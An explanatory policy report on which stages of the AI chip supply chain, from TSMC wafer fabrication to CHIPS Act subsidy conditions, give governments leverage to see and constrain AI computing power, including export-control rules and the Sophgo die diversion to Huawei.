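# Which Stages of the AI Hardware Supply Chain Give Regulators Oversight Leverage

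## From wafer to rented computing power, and what leverage means

An AI chip is a data-center processor designed for training and running AI models, such as the H100 from the US company Nvidia. The developer of a leading model typically needs tens of thousands of them working together. After design, a chip passes through five stages that a government might control: wafer fabrication, advanced packaging, server assembly, data-center siting and cloud provision. Oversight leverage is the ability to learn who holds or uses AI computing power and to make them comply with a rule. The stages differ greatly in how much leverage they offer.

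The United States already regulates part of this chain. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them to China, and it has revised the controls several times since. Those rules target foreign buyers. There is much less legal basis for using the same hardware to oversee AI developers in general, including American ones.

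### One chip's route

An H100 begins as a design by Nvidia, which owns no chip factory. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* put Nvidia's share of the graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) used for AI at more than 80% in 2025. AMD, also American, is its closest rival. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centers, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.

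Nvidia sends the H100 design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC's machines print the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for several dozen copies. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies, each with one copy of the circuit. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it.

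How dominant TSMC looks depends on which chips are counted. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5% of the overall foundry market, ahead of South Korea's Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced manufacturing processes at about 90%. According to the OECD, TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of AI chips used its technology. That is the company's own figure, and Huawei's growth since then has probably lowered it slightly.

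Advanced packaging turns bare dies into a finished AI chip by joining processor dies with memory. TSMC also packages the H100, using a process it calls CoWoS. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits in stacks beside the processor and comes from three firms. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron, of the United States, 18%. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) package many of the world's simpler chips. The main ones are ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States, and JCET and Tongfu in China. Foundries are doing more of the advanced packaging themselves.

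A server assembler then mounts the chips on boards, eight to a system in Nvidia's standard H100 design, and adds ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers do much of this work. Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, is Nvidia's server assembly partner, and Wu (2026), in *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai’s sales beat on continued AI demand*, reported that its quarterly sales rose 40%. Figures from Visible Alpha (2026) imply that AI systems bring in about two-thirds of revenue at Quanta, another Taiwanese assembler.

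Some assemblers sell servers directly to data-center owners, and others build them for brands that resell them. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), at the market-research firm IDC, found that direct sales by contract manufacturers made up 53.9% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 60.6% a year earlier. These figures cover all servers, but they suggest that a growing share of sales passes through at least one more firm between factory and user.

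The servers then go into data centers, where ownership of computing power is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, most of it in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, an estimate that leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

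The last step is usually a rental, so the machines' owners are often not their users. A cloud provider sells access to its machines over a network, by the hour or under a contract lasting years. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 67% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, AI and otherwise. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Some customers are also starting to become providers. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX had both entered the top ten cloud infrastructure companies for the first time.

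By May 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had reached the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Frontier labs were not using most of it, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates. A register of chip owners would therefore be a poor guide to who is training which models.

### What makes computing power governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. The paper, by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argues that computing power has four properties that the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) lack or have only in part.

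Large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of equipment and power in one place. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced. At eight chips per server, the cluster has 2,500 servers, each drawing 10.2 kilowatts. Together they need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. A site like that needs permits and a grid connection, and it is visible in satellite images.

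Computing power is excludable: whoever has the chip can keep others from using it by cutting off its network connection or power supply. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and nobody can recall it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Computing power is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

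Finally, the supply chain for computing power is concentrated, with a few firms dominating several of the steps. Entering the market is slow and expensive. ASML's ultraviolet machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A buyer refused by the existing suppliers therefore cannot quickly find or build another source.

Sastry and colleagues hold that these properties support three capacities: visibility (knowing who is developing and using AI), allocation (steering computing power toward some projects and away from others) and enforcement (responding when someone breaks a rule). Oversight leverage is roughly visibility and enforcement combined. The authors disagree among themselves about which policies are desirable, and they acknowledge the weak points. An operator can hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Even regulators who find the building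 can't tell from that which models run there, because most data centers mix AI with other work and only the operator can tell the two apart. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, which makes small deployments very hard to find. Training spread over many sites would weaken detection further, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability.

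The four properties also don't cover legal authority. A government may be able to see a data center by satellite but have no legal right to question its owner.

### Denial and oversight

People use "controlling AI chips" to describe two different aims. Denial means keeping chips, or the use of them, from particular foreign buyers. Oversight means being able to see and constrain whoever trains and runs powerful AI, at home as well as abroad. A denial rule works if the chip never reaches the buyer, but an oversight rule works only if the government can identify, question and, if necessary, stop whoever holds the chip.

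The gap shows in two scenarios from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Barnett and Scher, 2025). In the first, a US national project, the United States races to develop advanced AI and tries to stay ahead of every other country. In the second, which Barnett and Scher favor, governments have an "off switch," the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development anywhere and to halt it if they so decide. Export controls directly serve the first scenario, but they could succeed completely without placing new limits on American developers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under a national project, because the leading country may build systems it cannot steer, and keeping chips from its rivals does not remove that danger. The distinction between the two scenarios does not depend on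 their view that extinction is the default outcome.

If five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, a rule about foreign buyers doesn't cover most of it. For example, Nvidia needs no export license to sell servers to a data center in Texas. Google is an even harder case because it designs its own chips, installs them in its own buildings and trains its own models on them, so there is no outside customer to identify.

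A record of who bought a server and where it went helps with both denial and oversight, but the two aims can also conflict. Epoch AI found that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, after tighter US controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports there. That may be acceptable for denial if Huawei's chips are fewer or worse, but it weakens oversight because those chips pass through fewer companies within the US government's reach.

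### Licenses, conditions and customer checks

Governments have three main legal tools for this chain.

An export license is permission that a seller must get before an item leaves the country or, in some cases, changes hands abroad. In the United States, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set the licensing rules. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. They also cover some goods made entirely abroad, under the foreign direct product rule.

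Licensing rules are stricter for some destinations than others. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In its revision of the chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted a presumption of denial for license applications covering Macau and D:5 countries, with case-by-case review for certain items, and a presumption of approval for other destinations. The presumption of approval does not apply to a buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese firm cannot get easier treatment by buying through a subsidiary in a third country. Controls can be tightened or loosened over time. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to ship Chinese customers the H200, a more advanced chip than the one it had previously sold in China.

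The second tool is a condition on public money. A company that accepts a government subsidy signs a contract promising to do or not do certain things. The US CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes companies that build chip factories in the United States, works this way. A firm that declines the money isn't bound by the conditions, and the usual penalty for breaking them is having to repay the subsidy. Unlike an export license, a funding condition can cover what a company does at home.

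The third is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea from banking. It requires a seller to establish who its customer is and to keep or report that information. A KYC rule provides information about customers and need not forbid any sale, but it penalizes sellers who fail to check. Cloud providers are the obvious candidates for such a rule because they already have accounts, invoices and usage logs for every customer.

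The newest American measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It tightens the terms on which foundries and packagers may export advanced chips, requires licenses for shipments to more countries, and requires a license for chips bound for data centers that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5.

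### Putting a number on a chip

A rule about "powerful" chips needs a measure of power. The American one is total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each value it handles. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. "Dense" means that the figure assumes no shortcut for skipping zeros. So

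TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length keeps TPP from favoring one number format over another. A chip usually performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit values as on 8-bit values, and half the speed times double the length gives the same TPP. This makes chips from different designers comparable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that Google's TPUv7 performs roughly 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, which implies a TPP of around 36,000.

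TPP is a crude measure of a chip's theoretical performance. Actual speed also depends on other factors, such as memory, so two chips with equal TPP can perform quite differently. But its simplicity helps regulators, because an official can calculate TPP from a data sheet without running the chip. The EAR use TPP to place the most powerful AI chips, including the H100, in control category 3A090.a.

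### Five questions to ask of each stage

How much leverage a stage gives depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What share of AI chips passes through it? A stage that half the chips bypass gives half a picture. It also matters how much else passes through. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Nearly every AI chip goes through a TSMC wafer plant, in other words, but there it is mixed in with a far larger flow of other products. At the packaging line it has little other company.

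2. What do the firms there know? A foundry knows whose design it is making and in what quantity. It has no particular reason to know who will be using the chip two years later. A cloud provider knows the paying customer and the number of chips in use, though not necessarily what the customer is computing.

3. What penalty does the government hold? It might be a fine, the repayment of a subsidy, the refusal of a license, or a place on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign parties to whom sales need special permission. A penalty works only on a firm that has something to lose by it.

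4. Which government has jurisdiction? The H100's route runs through American design, Dutch machines, Taiwanese fabrication and largely South Korean memory before it reaches a data center that could be almost anywhere. Washington has legal claims on several of those steps, but it often depends on another government's cooperation to inspect a factory or question its staff.

5. How long does control last once the item moves on? A manufacturer's hold on a chip largely ends at delivery, and the hardware then stays in service for several years, during which it can be resold, moved or rented out. Epoch AI's production timings put fabrication about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before, so a check at either point gives early warning but says little about where the chip ends up. A cloud provider is in the opposite position. It learns of a customer late, but it keeps the machine,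 and it can end that customer's access on any day of the contract.

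## Wafer fabrication: what a foundry knows and can be made to do

TSMC makes nearly every AI chip produced outside China, so a government that wanted an early count could ask that one company. A foundry can count its output precisely, but it knows much less about who its real customers are.

### What a foundry has on file

To make a chip, a foundry needs the customer's design file, which contains the pattern for each layer of the circuit. It uses the file to prepare masks, the stencils through which its machines print. The foundry therefore knows the exact size of the die and which manufacturing process, or "node," it requires. It also tracks every wafer through the plant and knows whom it bills.

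| Question | What the foundry can answer | Where its knowledge stops |
|---|---|---|
| Which design? | Layout, die size and node | How powerful the finished chip will be |
| How many? | Wafers started, scrapped and shipped | How many chips survive packaging elsewhere |
| Who is paying? | The company that placed the order | Whether that company is acting for another |
| Where do the wafers go? | The first delivery address, usually a packager | The data center where the chips end up |
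| What are they for? | Whatever the customer states | Who trains or runs a model on them |

A foundry can print the H100's 80 billion transistors without knowing how fast the chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives two reasons. A contract can forbid the foundry to analyze confidential material such as the design file, and even with permission, it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file. A customer trying to evade the controls can understate what the chip will do. It can also order a die that looks modest and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful chip.

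BIS therefore preferred criteria that companies can check themselves, and the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 relies on them. A foundry can verify the node immediately and confirm the transistor count with the packager.

### From wafers to chips

The standard wafer is 300 millimeters across, with an area of about 70,700 mm². An H100 die measures 814 mm². Dividing one by the other gives almost 87, but the dies are rectangles on a round wafer, and those that overlap the edge are useless. A common approximation subtracts this loss:

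dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. For the H100 this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or roughly 63 whole dies.

Some of those will have defects. The share that works is called the yield, and foundries guard the figure closely. At an assumed yield of 80%, a wafer gives about 50 good dies, so a million chips need

1,000,000 ÷ (63 × 0.8) ≈ 19,800 wafers,

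or about 20,000.

A regulator with that wafer count could calculate firm limits on the number of chips supplied. Whatever the yield, 20,000 wafers of this design cannot produce more than 1.26 million chips. At yields between 60% and 90%, they would produce between about 760,000 and 1.13 million. The regulator would know this months before any customer had the chips, and would easily notice if orders doubled.

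Small quantities are harder to detect. The cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced needs only about 400 wafers, or 2% of the order above, so an error of two percentage points in the assumed yield would hide all of them.

A wafer count also means little without the chip design. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, as having two processor dies of about 665 mm² each. Its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². By the same approximation, one wafer holds enough dies for about 40 of the older chip or 71 of the newer one, before accounting for defects. Because a foundry's advanced lines mostly make other products, a plant's total output would reveal almost nothing about its AI chip production. The regulator would need separate figures for each customer and design, which are commercial secrets. Even those figures would not show which country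 the chips reached or who was using them.

A January 2026 US export rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies seeking to sell certain AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity from customers in the United States. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the company ships to US users. Because the exporter makes the capacity certification, BIS would need the foundry's own figures to check it.

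### How US law reaches a plant in Taiwan or South Korea

Ordinary US export law would not apply to a wafer shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, because the wafer never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule can still cover it, based on the tools used to make it. The rule is a family of rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's table *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists twelve, each combining an American input with a type of product and a destination or buyer.

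The advanced computing version of the foreign-direct product rule covers AI chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it applies to a foundry in four steps.

1. The plant uses a "major component," meaning equipment essential to production or testing, that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. The machine can come from anywhere. A Dutch or Japanese one counts if its maker used that technology to produce it.

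2. The chip falls into a listed category, such as 3A090.

3. The destination is within the rule's scope. In late 2024 that meant certain groups of countries, or any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The scope is now worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the November 2026 rule kept it that way.

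4. The chip is now "subject to the EAR," but that alone does not mean the foundry needs a license. It must check the chip's category, destination, buyer and use against the licensing rules, and then look for exceptions.

A separate version of the rule deals with specific buyers on the Entity List, including Huawei. It covers almost anything made in a plant with qualifying tools, including unfinished wafers. But it applies only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a listed company is party to the deal or that the item will go into something the company makes or buys.

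The rule would not cover a production line equipped without American technology, but no foundry seems close to building one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) cites supply-chain data to justify presuming that any integrated circuit comes from a plant with at least one qualifying US tool. The presumption was written for a rule about chipmaking equipment, but the reasoning holds for chips generally.

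American officials still need Taiwan's government to enforce the rule inside a Taiwanese plant, and Taiwan's laws may not match US law. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, unauthorized exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan. A reseller there could therefore break US law without breaking local law. Taiwan's government was considering curbs to align with the US, but its leaders were uncomfortable about restricting the industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest.

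American rules also affect South Korean companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the November 2026 rule sharply narrows a fast track for chips that pass through approved packaging companies. Foundries had used it to process orders from designers in third countries quickly. Washington wants to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies, but according to the article, the rule will probably also hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers.

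BIS's 2024 equipment controls largely exempt exports from listed countries that belong to multilateral export-control agreements and can restrict the key machines under their own laws. US regulators have more leverage over plants on American soil, particularly if the owners have accepted conditional federal subsidies.

### The dies that reached Huawei

In late 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC, which US sanctions barred from supplying Huawei. Earlier reports had attributed the die to SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied any connection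 with Huawei.

Reuters' sources described a simple route, which TechSpot summarized: Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, and Sophgo gave it to TSMC.

US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 2.9 million, from wafers worth around $500 million, according to MEXC. Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so even the lower estimate would be enough for a million chips. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several 910C samples.

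At about 80 dies per wafer, Patel's estimate implies more than 36,000 wafers of one design, nearly twice what a million H100s would need. A wafer count by customer would have clearly shown the order, but listed it under Sophgo's name.

What TSMC knew is less clear. TechSpot describes the supply as apparently inadvertent. But TSMC had more information than its customer's name, because it had made the original Ascend 910, which Sophgo's chip closely resembled. No public evidence shows that anyone at TSMC compared the two designs. This matters legally because a supplier can be liable for what it had reason to know.

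In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo and linked entities to its restricted trade list, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation into TSMC told Reuters, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post, that a settlement could cost the company $1 billion or more. The rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $1 billion would match Patel's estimate that they were worth $500 million. No fine or settlement with TSMC appears to have been announced since.

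TSMC has warned that it cannot guarantee its chips will stay out of China and that violations by its business partners could expose it to investigations and penalties, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*. A billion-dollar penalty would not hurt it much, because TSMC takes in about that much every two or three days, based on TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026.

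### Concentration and production registries

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues for protecting the concentration of chipmaking. The paper considers whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. It describes a regime that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centers.

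Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than old ones. Chips already sold have dispersed, some through smugglers who leave no formal records, while new ones come from a few plants with a few essential suppliers. More plants in more countries would make production harder to follow, and Barnett considers this difficult to reverse. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, governments should let the equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. A way to make chips without giant factories could also make production less concentrated, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely soon because manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

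Washington adopted controls on chipmaking equipment to deny other countries the technology, but the controls would also make oversight easier, because keeping the equipment out of more countries limits the number of plants that inspectors would have to visit. This holds whichever country is ahead in AI.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of computing supply and a chain of custody that follows chips from production to the organizations that assemble them into large clusters. Governments could also set caps and quotas on production. The paper compares the system to taxation. Production limits correspond to the tax code, licenses and customer checks to the tax that employers withhold from wages, and supply-chain reviews to audits.

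A foundry's wafer count would be a natural first entry in such a registry. If the foundry reported 20,000 wafers of H100 dies and the packagers reported only 700,000 finished chips, an auditor would have a discrepancy to investigate. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume the political will for this exists.

Unlike US export rules, a production quota would also limit the total supply of AI chips for all developers, including American ones. The foreign direct product rule is no basis for a quota, because it governs who may receive a chip, not how many a foundry may make.

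Fabrication is so concentrated that few stages, if any, offer a better early count of new chips. But regulators still can't get information from a foundry that it doesn't have. The Sophgo order went through the most concentrated point in the chain. Dependence on one company also makes severe penalties against it less credible. Washington's harshest option would be to cut off TSMC's American tools, parts and software, but Nvidia and Google would be among the first companies hurt, so a fine is far more likely.

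Production figures also become less informative as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs a cluster built from 400 wafers today, an equally capable model a year from now would need about 130 wafers at the slow rate and about seven at the fast rate. A count that started today would also miss every chip already in use.

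### Chinese production and the equipment controls

China is the main exception to TSMC's dominance, and its production is growing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the forecast conservative. At the 2026 rate, SMIC could process the 20,000 wafers in the H100 example in ten days, though its older process produces less powerful dies. SemiAnalysis calculated that output could reach tens of millions of dies a year if all that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend line, but SMIC's advanced lines also make other chips.

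Domestic chips are displacing Nvidia's in China. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese designers were set to dominate the country's AI server market. By August, analysts expected domestic suppliers to take 90% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that data on Nvidia's sales there are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*).

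Critics of export controls see these figures as proof that the controls speed up substitution, because restricting Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers, revenue and a reason to improve. The timing of Huawei's rise supports this somewhat, but the controls cannot be the whole cause. BIS notes that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so Beijing would probably have moved toward domestic suppliers anyway, though more slowly.

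The reply to the critics is that Chinese companies can hold 90% of their home market and still make too few chips to satisfy it. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but that supply could not keep up with demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says the 960 is expected to go on sale in 2027 and that Huawei's products still trail Nvidia's best.

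Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950PR, shows how large the gap is. Epoch AI credits it with 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,000 × 4 = 8,000, about half that of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. The two chips use almost the same area of processor silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve its yield, since a defect ruins less silicon when the dies are small. Many of the larger dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, and the 950 must rely much more on SMIC.

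Restrictions on chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. BIS tightened the equipment controls in December 2024 after finding that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. The new rules can cover a foreign machine merely because it contains a chip made in a plant that uses US tools.

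The evidence so far suggests that equipment controls have limited both the number and the quality of Chinese AI chips, but not permanently. SemiAnalysis forecasts nearly 80% growth in SMIC's advanced capacity over two years, and Huawei is building its own plants, some of which the export controls don't cover. Memory may limit chip output before wafer capacity does. Patel expected China to run short of HBM by the end of 2025, with its domestic producers still far from mass production. In such a shortage, spare wafer capacity at SMIC would not lead to more finished AI chips.

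Oversight depends on who can see those wafers. On paper, the foreign direct product rule extends to SMIC too if its plants use American tools, but a company already under heavy US restrictions has little more to lose. Beijing could count SMIC's wafers as easily as Taipei could count TSMC's. Barnett's regime would need Beijing to do this, because it relies on an agreement that lets the United States and China verify each other's compliance. Without that agreement, a registry would miss more chips every year, both inside China and abroad. The Straits Times lists Malaysia and Egypt among the markets that Huawei is exploring.

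## Conditions attached to CHIPS Act money

At a subsidized plant in Arizona or Texas, American officials can rely on a contract the company has signed, so they don't need Taipei's help. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for building, expanding or modernizing such plants, and the Commerce Department attaches conditions to every award. By July 2026 the department had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

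The conditions let the Commerce Department monitor the funded factories closely and give it some power over what their owners build in China. They barely address who ends up using the chips.

### From application to payment

Under the U.S. Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America*, an applicant must determine what its plant will make and which customers, or categories of customers, it plans to sell to. It also needs a plan to reduce security risks in its supply chain. The Commerce Department signs a preliminary memorandum with promising applicants, examines their proposals more closely and then negotiates a final contract.

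Intel's contract is public, apart from some redacted figures. As signed in November 2024, the *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) offered Intel up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, payable in installments. To collect each installment, Intel had to complete a milestone and submit invoices. Commerce would pay no more than Intel had spent, up to a cap for each milestone. Milestones across the program include constructing buildings, installing equipment and reaching minimum production levels.

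GAO describes three kinds of deadline in these contracts. A company faces no penalty for missing an "anticipated completion date." If it misses a "due date," it loses the payment for that milestone. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the "clawback date," Commerce may demand the return of money it has already paid.

Intel's contract also let Commerce, the department's inspector general and GAO inspect the funded plants and examine their books. Intel could withhold manufacturing recipes and trade secrets unrelated to the project. It could have to repay funds if it missed deadlines, broke the national-security rules, used a plant for an unauthorized purpose, or sold subsidized equipment without reinvesting the proceeds or paying the government its share.

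### The national-security guardrails

The CHIPS Act includes two restrictions, known as guardrails, meant to keep companies from taking American subsidies and then expanding in China. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) turns them into detailed rules. The guardrails apply to "foreign countries of concern," which by law include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

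The first guardrail, the Expansion Clawback, bars a recipient, for ten years from the date of the award, from making a "significant transaction" that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. The ban also covers the recipient's affiliated group, roughly the companies linked to it by at least 80% ownership, so an award to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary restricts what its Taiwanese parent can build in China.

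A material expansion adds cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space that increases an existing plant's capacity by more than 5% over the level recorded in the award agreement. Capacity is the number of wafers a wafer plant can start in a year, or the number of packages a packaging plant can produce. The original wording seemed to leave out new plants, so in December 2023 the Department of Commerce (2023) amended it to count any new plant as a material expansion.

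There are two exceptions for older, "legacy" chips, which for processors generally means the 28-nanometer generation or earlier:

1. A recipient may expand an existing plant that makes legacy chips. But if additions raise the plant's capacity by 10% or more over the life of the agreement, and the agreement did not provide for them, it no longer qualifies as an existing plant.

2. A recipient may build or expand legacy capacity that mainly serves the local market. At least 85% of the plant's output, by value, must go into final products that people use in that country.

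The ban and both exceptions were still in force in June 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*.

### An expansion that triggers repayment

Suppose a company has received $2 billion and also owns a plant in China that makes 16-nanometer processors. Its award agreement records the plant's capacity as 600,000 wafer starts a year. The 5% allowance is therefore

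600,000 × 0.05 = 30,000 wafers a year.

In the third year of the award, the company adds a cleanroom that can handle 24,000 more wafers, a 4% increase. In the fifth year it plans a production line for another 12,000. Each addition is below the limit, but the rule counts a series of additions together:

(24,000 + 12,000) ÷ 600,000 = 6%.

The chips are too advanced for either legacy exception. If the new line is a "significant transaction," a term the rule doesn't define, building it would breach the guardrail. The company would then owe the full $2 billion, even though the breach was only one percentage point over the limit.

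A plant making 40-nanometer chips could add the same 6% under the first exception. If it added 60,000 wafers, it would reach the 10% limit and have to meet the 85% test instead. A plant that sold a fifth of its output for use outside China would fail that test.

Companies must tell Commerce about such plans in advance, even if they believe an exception applies. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. Commerce then has 90 days to reach an initial decision, the company has 14 days to contest it, and Commerce has another 60 days to make a final decision. The process can take 164 days, not counting pauses while Commerce waits for more information. A company that loses must abandon the project and certify within 45 days that it has done so. Commerce can waive repayment if the company signs and follows an agreement that reduces the security risk.

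These thresholds matter to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are large recipients with plants in China. They can still improve those plants to some extent, because the definition covers added space and production lines, and replacing old machines with faster ones on an existing line does not appear to count.

### Joint research and licensing

The second guardrail, the Technology Clawback, applies for the term of the award. It bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern," or licensing technology to one, if the work involves a sensitive technology or product. Foreign entities of concern include companies based in China, companies in which the Chinese government holds at least 25%, and anyone on the Entity List. The sensitive products include many chips already under export control, such as the AI chips in category 3A090.

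"Knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to ask who its research partner is. The penalty is again repayment of the full award.

Commerce made several exceptions after companies objected that the draft would disrupt ordinary business. Recipients may work on industry standards, license patents and share technical information that lets a customer design chips for the recipient to make. They may also share what a Chinese OSAT needs to package an existing product. Commerce considered this low-risk because packagers work on chips that someone else has already fabricated. It refused a similar exception for research with suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, saying such research could help China produce advanced chips for its military.

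The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) describes the guardrails as separate from export controls and broader than them. For example, a Chinese plant making 28-nanometer chips for export might need no American license, but a CHIPS recipient that built one could lose its award.

### What Commerce learns, and what it doesn't ask

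Through applications, contracts and notices, Commerce can learn:

- the capacity of each funded plant, its construction progress and the type of chips it will make, along with the capacity of the recipient's existing plants in countries of concern;
- the project's costs, expected profits and ownership, including, in Intel's case, any outside investor that acquires more than 5% of the company;
- the supply-chain weaknesses that the company has identified and its plans for dealing with them;
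- planned expansions in countries of concern, including the other parties involved, their ownership, the current and planned chip types, and the capacity before and after.

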